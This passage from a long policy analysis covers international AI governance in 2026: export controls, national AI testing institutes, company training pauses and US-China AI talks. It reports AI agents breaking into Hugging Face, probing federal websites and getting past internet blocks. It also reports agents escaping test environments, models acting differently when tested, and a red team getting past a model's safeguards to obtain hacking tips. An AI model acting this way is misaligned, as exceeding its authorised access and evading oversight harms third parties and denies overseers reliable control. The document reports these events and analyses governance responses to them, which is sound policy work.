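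China's chip industry threatens the power to refuse more directly. The research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80% of their home market for AI servers in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21% in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). American controls probably encouraged some of this shift, so using the power to refuse may weaken that power. A system that covered Chinese chips would need China's cooperation.

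### Controls that governments can trade away

Export controls are also useful in trade talks. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year, in return for concessions that included a suspension of China's new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*, 2025). The 25% payment on H200 sales also gives the government a financial interest in approving them. In November 2026, Trump suggested in an interview that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

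The evidence is mixed. The American trade negotiator, Jamieson Greer, said after the September 2026 summit that his side had taken national security controls "off the table". The remote-access rule followed in November, days before Trump met Xi again, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The affiliates rule did not survive trade talks, and the next round will show whether BIS keeps the remote-access rule.

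Congress could make the controls harder to bargain away by writing them into statute. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would let legislators block individual licences by joint resolution. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition. The bill would make the power to refuse licences more durable, but that power would still apply only to foreign buyers.

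Some supporters of compute governance would use control over the chip supply to promote AI safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving frontier developers access to the newest chips only if they take part in a regulatory scheme. A developer that refused inspection would lose access to those chips, wherever it was based. BIS already attaches conditions to chip sales, but in December 2026 none concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train.

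## Government testing institutes and expert panels

An authority cannot tell from chip records whether a finished model would help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. It needs people who know how to test models. Several governments have hired such people since 2023, and two international groups of experts now summarise the research for governments. As of December 2026 there was no international technical body that assessed every frontier model, but one could grow out of this work and perhaps also inspect the companies that build the models.

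### Four possible institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, identify eight functions that international bodies might perform and group them into four models. Five of the eleven researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would oversee. The models are:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, where experts would try to agree on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science
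- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it
- an AI Safety Project, where researchers from many countries would work on safety with large computing resources, much as physicists do at CERN

The Governance Organization is the main candidate for a dominant arrangement because only it could come to decide who may build what. Its monitoring could be mild or intrusive. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Officials might check whether each country has adopted and enforced the rules, as in civil aviation. Or inspectors might visit large data centres, which would partly resemble nuclear safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes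 more intrusive.

A 2023 paper found some early work on expert agreement and technical standards, but very little oversight or certification. The first government testing institutes opened a few months later.

### Britain's institute

In 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. One of its leaders had met members of Australia's government, which then opened its own centre.

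According to its website, the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Recruitment may limit the institute more than funding does. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

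The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the announcement in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes critics who thought this focus too narrow. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control those that do not, and how AI could manipulate people. Its purpose has therefore narrowed less than its name suggests, although its listed research areas do not include bias or discrimination.

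### America's centre

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the latest name fits that order.

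The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a 2026 budget of about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the British institute's, but it has agreements with five of the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when the centre said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* reports that developers may hand over models with some or all of their safeguards removed, which helps testers see what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals.

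The centre's access was growing, but its independence was in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a secondhand account, says one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months.

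The centre is still active. In October it published ten voluntary practices, written with two federal security agencies, for incidents in which AI agents bypass their controls during training or testing. The practices include reporting such incidents to the government. But outsiders can no longer see the results of the centre's model tests, so they cannot judge how well it does its main job.

### What a test result can compel

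In the spring of 2026, the British institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After about six hours, the team had got past the model's safeguards and obtained hacking tips. It reported this to OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

The institute could share this result with ministers, intelligence agencies and other governments, or publish it. It could not make OpenAI repair the safeguards, delay a release or withdraw the model, because it has no regulatory power. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate, since it was getting expert testing and would not want customers to discover the weakness first. These reasons are weaker when a repair would be expensive or would delay a product while competitors went ahead. The institute would then have to rely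 on ministers or the public to pressure the company.

Testing a model is also not the same as inspecting its developer. The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be partly true, because a company can discuss its methods without opening its records. Ho and colleagues note that outsiders can attack a model effectively through the same kind of access customers have. Studying its inner workings, however, requires its weights, which a company has good reason to protect.

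### Three weeks without the newest models

Britain's institute also depends on the American government. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. In September it did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) counts this dispute as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

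The wider reason, which emerged in late September, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. An official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

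The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models. These included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

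The institute has survived some pressure, but a minister recovered its access to models by persuasion, and the White House could ask companies to withhold them again. A treaty body without a right of access would face the same risk from every country with a frontier developer.

### Giving the testers legal backing

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs on the business and science committee found that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. They listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or stop unsafe development. They propose a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and forbid releases. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society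 should accept.

Separating the tester from the regulator may help to keep companies talking to the tester. It also means that the institute could become the testing laboratory of an international body, but someone else would have to build the body's regulatory authority.

The government has moved more cautiously. When Narayan set out his plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to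 follow in secondary legislation.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a power to gather information after an incident in which people lost oversight or control of an AI agent. He adds that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would capture. Smith opposes the clause, while Miller, who works for a technology company, wants a stronger one, so each has a reason to stress a different part of it. The bill was still before MPs in November.

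Britain has limited means of enforcing such a law. Smith points out that it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. This dependence complicates Ho and colleagues' idea that countries could refuse to import AI from places without certified rules, much as they bar flights from places that fail aviation standards. A country that refused American models would lose a great deal, and a developer might decide that the British market was not worth an inspection.

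In the United States, a power to halt dangerous releases is still only a proposal. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the new Congress to create this power and make incident reporting compulsory.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China was not a member, although it has since formed a comparable institute. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

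Like the national bodies, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The new name arguably describes the members' joint work more accurately, since they mainly compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model because they phrase questions differently or allow it more attempts, so an international inspector would need standard rules for both. The British institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A treaty body could adopt this software and take on the people who know it, even if the network had closed by then.

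The network has no power over developers or its own members. The European Commission's AI Office takes part, but the other members cannot use its legal powers.

### Two panels of experts

Two bodies resemble the Commission on Frontier AI. The first is the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper on institutions and sits on the British institute's advisory board. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies. The 2026 edition warned that testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only under test could therefore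 pass the testing institutes' checks.

The United Nations General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce a yearly summary of the evidence. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss that evidence, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

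The panels have different strengths. Bengio's group controls its own text, so it can publish quickly, but no government has to accept the result. The UN panel has a mandate from most of the world's governments, but not the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. The IPCC gets governments to approve its summaries line by line, which makes the summaries harder for those governments to reject later. One of its recent assessments also drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Ho and colleagues doubted that research on advanced AI was mature enough to protect a similar AI panel from politics.

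| Model in the 2023 paper | Nearest existing bodies | Main thing missing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel | American support for the UN panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Testing institutes and their network | Binding standards and a right to inspect |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | No close match | Shared access; the United States has restricted foreign access instead |
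| AI Safety Project | The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund | Joint laboratories with access to frontier models |

The Alignment Project has a small budget for its role. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that new partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million and that it was supporting 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each if all the money went to them. That is enough to fund research in many places, but not to build anything like CERN.

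### Could a treaty body take over this work?

On a hopeful reading, governments are already building parts of an international inspectorate that they have not yet agreed to create. They have trained testers, published tools, compared methods and persuaded companies to hand over unreleased models. A new agency might take over the testing agreements, much as the IAEA took over American nuclear inspections. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

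A more sceptical reading is that each institute increasingly serves its own government. The US government wants to review models before its allies see them, and its centre has stopped publishing. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain, too, is using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. A national security agency will not want to share knowledge of such weaknesses, for the same reason that the knowledge is valuable to it.

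The name changes are poor evidence for the sceptical reading. The British institute kept studying loss of control after its renaming, and the American centre signed up three more developers after dropping "safety" from its name. Interest in security does not rule out an international body, since security concerns also led governments to create nuclear safeguards. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a treaty body cannot take over results and methods that governments withhold.

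So far the British evidence mostly fits the hopeful reading and the American evidence the sceptical one. The American evidence should count for more, because an international inspector would have to work mainly with American companies.

Some future events would help decide between the readings. A government might accept another institute's test of a model instead of repeating it, or ask for a joint test of a model built by one of its own companies. Either step would require it to trust a foreign body with something valuable. An agreement might also guarantee the British institute access to American models without a new White House decision each time. If the US government again withheld a model from its closest partner, a worldwide right of inspection would look less likely.

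Publication is easier to track. CAISI could resume publishing and report a serious fault in an American model, or it could publish only on foreign models. The division of work inside the institutes also matters, because a treaty body could take over tests for loss of control more easily than secret work on a government's own networks.

The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 will test whether the national bodies are drifting apart. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Burnham has committed to pushing for major safeguards before the summit, after a letter from the institute and a cyberattack on the government's welfare department. Leaders could easily issue a statement praising cooperation on testing even if the national bodies were drifting apart. A permanent secretariat with a budget, staff on loan from several institutes and a list of models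 it may test would be much stronger evidence that they are not.

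## Company pauses and the US-China dialogue on AI

A testing institute can find that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to decide whether to slow development. One arrangement that could become dominant is a limit on pace, in which the main developers or their governments agree in advance when to slow or stop, and then do so together. Nobody had made such an agreement by December 2026, but two leading companies had stopped some of their own training that summer and autumn, and the United States and China had begun to talk about AI accidents.

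### What an agreed limit would need

A working limit would need at least four elements:

- a shared trigger that every party recognises, such as a type of accident, a dangerous ability or a size of training run
- several parties that stop together, so that none of them gains by continuing
- verification, so that each party can check that the others have stopped
- a rule for resuming, which states what has to change first and who decides that it has changed

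The parties would also have to define what counts as stopping. A company can halt a training run, keep a finished model from customers, or bar its own staff from using it. A developer that delays a release but continues training may release a better model later.

Agreement matters because of what a company loses if it stops alone. As a rough model, a company stops when:

H > D + L

H is the harm the company expects to avoid by pausing, including further accidents, lawsuits and new regulation. D is the direct cost of delay, and L is what the company loses because its rivals keep going. Suppose D is 3 and L is 5. The company will pause alone only if H is above 8. If everyone pauses and L falls to zero, it will pause whenever H is above 3. An agreement would make a difference when H is between 3 and 8, provided each company trusts the others to keep to it.

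### What the companies stopped

OpenAI was the first company to pause work, immediately pausing some runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

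On 18 August OpenAI announced a longer list of measures. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes its statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its later account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), dates the restart to 28 August. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

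At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed security failures of its own. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it had also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Press Trust of India linked the pause to a different event on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access. These differing accounts of one company's pause suggest that several companies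 would need a far more exact definition to act on the same trigger.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision entirely to the company. It restarted on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, but did not disclose this publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped in response would have had no public notice for three weeks that OpenAI was training again.

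OpenAI tested its defences before restarting by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

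Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release did not require OpenAI to stop training.

| Episode in 2026 | What prompted it | Who stopped | Who decided when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and stricter security standards | OpenAI | OpenAI; largest run restarted 28 August |
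| Anthropic's pause, disclosed 31 August | Its own security failures | Anthropic | Anthropic, after several weeks |
| OpenAI's pause of 25 September | Agents that exceeded their limits | OpenAI | OpenAI; training restarted 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Failed internal tests | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI's new internal rules contain the closest thing to a working trigger for a pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff who receive an alert about a model's conduct have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. A joint agreement could copy both the deadline and the default to pausing. But the rule applies only to individual runs within OpenAI, and the company can change it.

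### The July letter and Amodei's essay

In July, AI company employees who wanted more than separate pauses published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a slowdown. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports more than 1,300 signatories. Their support matters because companies would struggle to replace so many specialists. But signing a statement is much easier than refusing to work on a training run, and most signatories could not have stopped a run.

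Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September and proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. The other two, which contain most of what an agreed limit would need, remained proposals.

This is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop much of its pledge to pause unilaterally. In the model's terms, Anthropic was unwilling to accept L and later asked for an arrangement that would remove it. Axios reports that the company had already called for a global pause in a June blog post.

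Other company heads responded within days. According to ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither gave a date, a trigger or a length of time. By contrast, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

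Zuckerberg's example partly supports his argument. If every company delays a model when it finds a problem, a common rule would add little in those cases. It would matter when a company sees a risk to others but little to itself, or when it fears falling behind competitors. His remark also shows how a voluntary pause could block a binding one, since a company can cite its own restraint as a reason not to adopt a binding rule.

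Opinion inside Meta may be less settled than this suggests. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, and urged researchers to leave what he called the "default path". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

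Even companies willing to pause would probably need a government's help, because competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law and cannot bind developers in other countries.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before President Biden left office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated dialogue largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more concerned with security and managing risks.

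The current dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. Officials first discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg noted that these talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

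On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement also covered a separate incident channel, which is supposed to help the two governments keep serious accidents from escalating. The Greek outlet InfoCom found that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

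In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and assign technical staff to the work. Triolo expects an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country to be one likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to be limited to more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

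The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The United States also had no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents, although California had one and New York's was about to take effect. A channel between governments can only pass on what those governments know, and the European Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press.

The channel's most useful contribution to limiting the pace of AI development would nevertheless be an agreed threshold for alerts. If the two governments agreed on what counts as a serious incident, they would already have much of the definition of a trigger for a pause. They would still have to decide that such an incident obliges anyone to stop. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue without any commitment to slow AI development.

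The Cold War offers an analogy. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and in May 1972 they agreed to cap their long-range missiles. Both agreements came from the same negotiations, so the first did not necessarily cause the second. The two governments could also count each other's missile silos from satellites, whereas nobody can tell from a photograph of a data centre whether a company has paused training.

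### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so the White House could count it as the promised exchange. It is less clear whether officials held a separate session on AI. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December, although The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November.

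The two governments differ on which talks count as the first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry treated the September talks as the first. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration scheduled the first talks for November.

Washington and Beijing also give the talks different names and purposes. Washington named the dialogue after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry continued to call it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, presented the talks as a path to global governance with the United Nations at its centre. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any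 form of globalist regulation". China may therefore see the dialogue as a first step towards an international system that Trump rejects.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in a similar way. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's version, in which Xi appealed more broadly for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's official summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the US had not yet released its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* went to press.

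Trump's position is unclear. In September he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", arguing that people who wanted to do so were trying to stop a country that was leading China "by a lot". On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", since superintelligence (SI) might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not describe the guardrails or say when negotiations would start. He may have changed his mind, or he may think of guardrails as measures that would not slow development. The second reading fits better with his remark at the same press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

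Global Times also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A limit on pace would make it hard to do both. If both countries stopped where they are now, China would have to accept being behind. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, China could catch up while American companies waited. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

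The dialogue also depends on the trade relationship. Treasury Secretary Bessent set it up with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In 2024, security officials and diplomats had led the American side. Economic officials meet often, which makes it easier to keep the talks going. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new American restriction on chips took effect on the day the presidents met, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too.

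### Feasible together, or only alone?

The company pauses show that a frontier developer can halt important training runs, keep its customers and start again. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders cannot check how great the cost was, but idle researchers and postponed runs are probably expensive. OpenAI also stopped while its rivals were free to continue. Other things being equal, a company prepared to do that should find it easier to stop when its rivals do too.

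OpenAI's agents, however, had broken into another company, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had to expect lawsuits, investigations and perhaps another attack if they carried on as before. This made H unusually high in the rough model, so each had good reason to stop alone. None of the 2026 pauses tested the difficult cases for a joint limit, in which a company's own systems have not failed and stopping is worthwhile only if its rivals stop as well.

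The pauses were also short. SmarterX expects openly available models to match the leading ones after 6 to 12 months, so a two-week pause would use up only 4% to 8% of that lead. Losing two weeks to a close competitor could matter more, but it is still a small loss compared with a year-long limit. tbreak points out that OpenAI's August pause covered training but kept its service running for customers, so the company could keep earning money.

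The two companies' pauses in the same summer are closer to spurious diffusion than to the beginning of coordination, because both companies had just discovered that their agents could escape from test environments. SmarterX suggests that other companies were probably slowing down quietly, but a quiet slowdown can't reassure a rival, and nobody can distinguish it from an ordinary delay.

The pauses only slightly change the odds that a joint limit becomes dominant, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of a joint limit becoming dominant is 10%, and a company would pause after its own security failure in 90% of the futures where that happens and 80% of the others. Seeing such a pause would raise the chance to only about 11%. A pause would be stronger evidence if the company's own systems were sound and it was responding to a rival's accident. If that would happen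 in 20% of the futures where a joint limit becomes dominant and 4% of the others, seeing it would raise the chance from 10% to about 36%.

Outside observers disagreed about the August announcement. According to tbreak, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge dismissed it as "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies can be relied on to restrain themselves without government supervision. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said that the details and follow-through mattered. Both can be right, since a pause may reduce the danger from one company's models while adding very little evidence that several companies could stop together.

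At present the pauses are better precursors of self-regulation, in which each company decides when its own work has become too risky, than of a joint limit. They would become more relevant to a joint limit if two companies published the same trigger for pausing, or if a company let outsiders confirm both that it had stopped and that it was ready to resume. The governments' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. A written definition of a serious incident would be a modest result, but it would give officials using the channel something to act on, and it would be harder to produce than another promise of guardrails.

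## How foresight studies turn precursors into scenarios

The incident channel between the United States and China could grow into a joint limit on AI development, or the two governments could use it to report accidents to each other while they keep racing. A scenario writer can start from this channel and describe either future convincingly, so readers need to know how the writer used it. The channel may have given the writer the idea for the scenario, made an idea from elsewhere easier to believe, or been a reason to rank one future above another. Or the writer may have used it to choose a signpost, an observable event named in advance that would show which scenario is coming about.

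Four recent studies of AI's future use existing institutions in different ways, and one of them contains no scenarios at all.

### Five dimensions and four analogies

The political scientist Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, begins with five disagreements that have been prominent in AI policy since about 2016:

- whether a central authority or many separate bodies should govern AI
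- how strictly anyone should monitor and enforce the rules
- whether rules should adapt quickly or stay stable
- whether companies should lead or share control with governments and the public
- whether rules should focus on technical problems such as bias and safety, or also cover wider social effects

If each dimension had only two settings, there would be 32 possible combinations. Schiff thinks some settings go together more naturally than others, so he takes four ready-made combinations from other fields.

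In aviation, a United Nations agency sets standards with more than 190 member states, national authorities enforce them, and auditors check how well each country does so. In climate policy, governments share broad goals, but under the 2015 Paris Agreement they choose their own targets. Most have missed those targets, and any country can leave the agreement. Private certifiers check much organic food. Some work for the producers they check, so those producers can pick a lenient certifier. Open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, has no formal enforcement. Contributors rely on shared norms and on being able to see each other's work.

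These four systems are analogies rather than precursors, because none of them governs AI. Schiff turns to precursors next, taking "initial indicators" such as the EU's AI Act and the national testing institutes and asking which analogy they most resemble on each dimension. On centralisation, he finds the climate regime closest, because governments agree on principles internationally and decide the details at home. On monitoring, he finds a mixture of strict testing rules as in aviation, published safety reports as in open-source software, and auditors for hire as in organic food.

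Schiff also ranks three proposed kinds of international body by how much traction they have gained. He puts expert panels like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first, followed by shared research and then by monitoring like the IAEA's. He gives no measure of traction, but points to how often governments set up expert bodies.

Events up to December 2026 support this order. Two expert panels were at work, shared research had only a small British-led fund, and no international body inspected AI developers. But this was a fairly easy test, because governments give up almost nothing when experts summarise the evidence, and the ranking may reflect only that governments do the easy things first.

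The comparison with climate policy has held up less well. Both fields have broad declarations and weak enforcement, but governments in the Paris Agreement set national targets and report on them, and they have no such system for AI. The talks between Washington and Beijing are bilateral and have no published text, so they resemble early arms control talks more than a climate conference.

Schiff also noted that people were less likely to think state and local governments had the expertise to manage AI, but California, New York and Illinois enacted America's main laws on frontier developers. His comparison with organic food was more accurate, because Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors.

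He warned that a shocking event, such as a major cyber incident, could change the direction of AI governance. The attack on Hugging Face was such an event. American and European authorities reacted within months, but by December governments had not agreed on any binding international rules.

### Nine factors and 512 combinations

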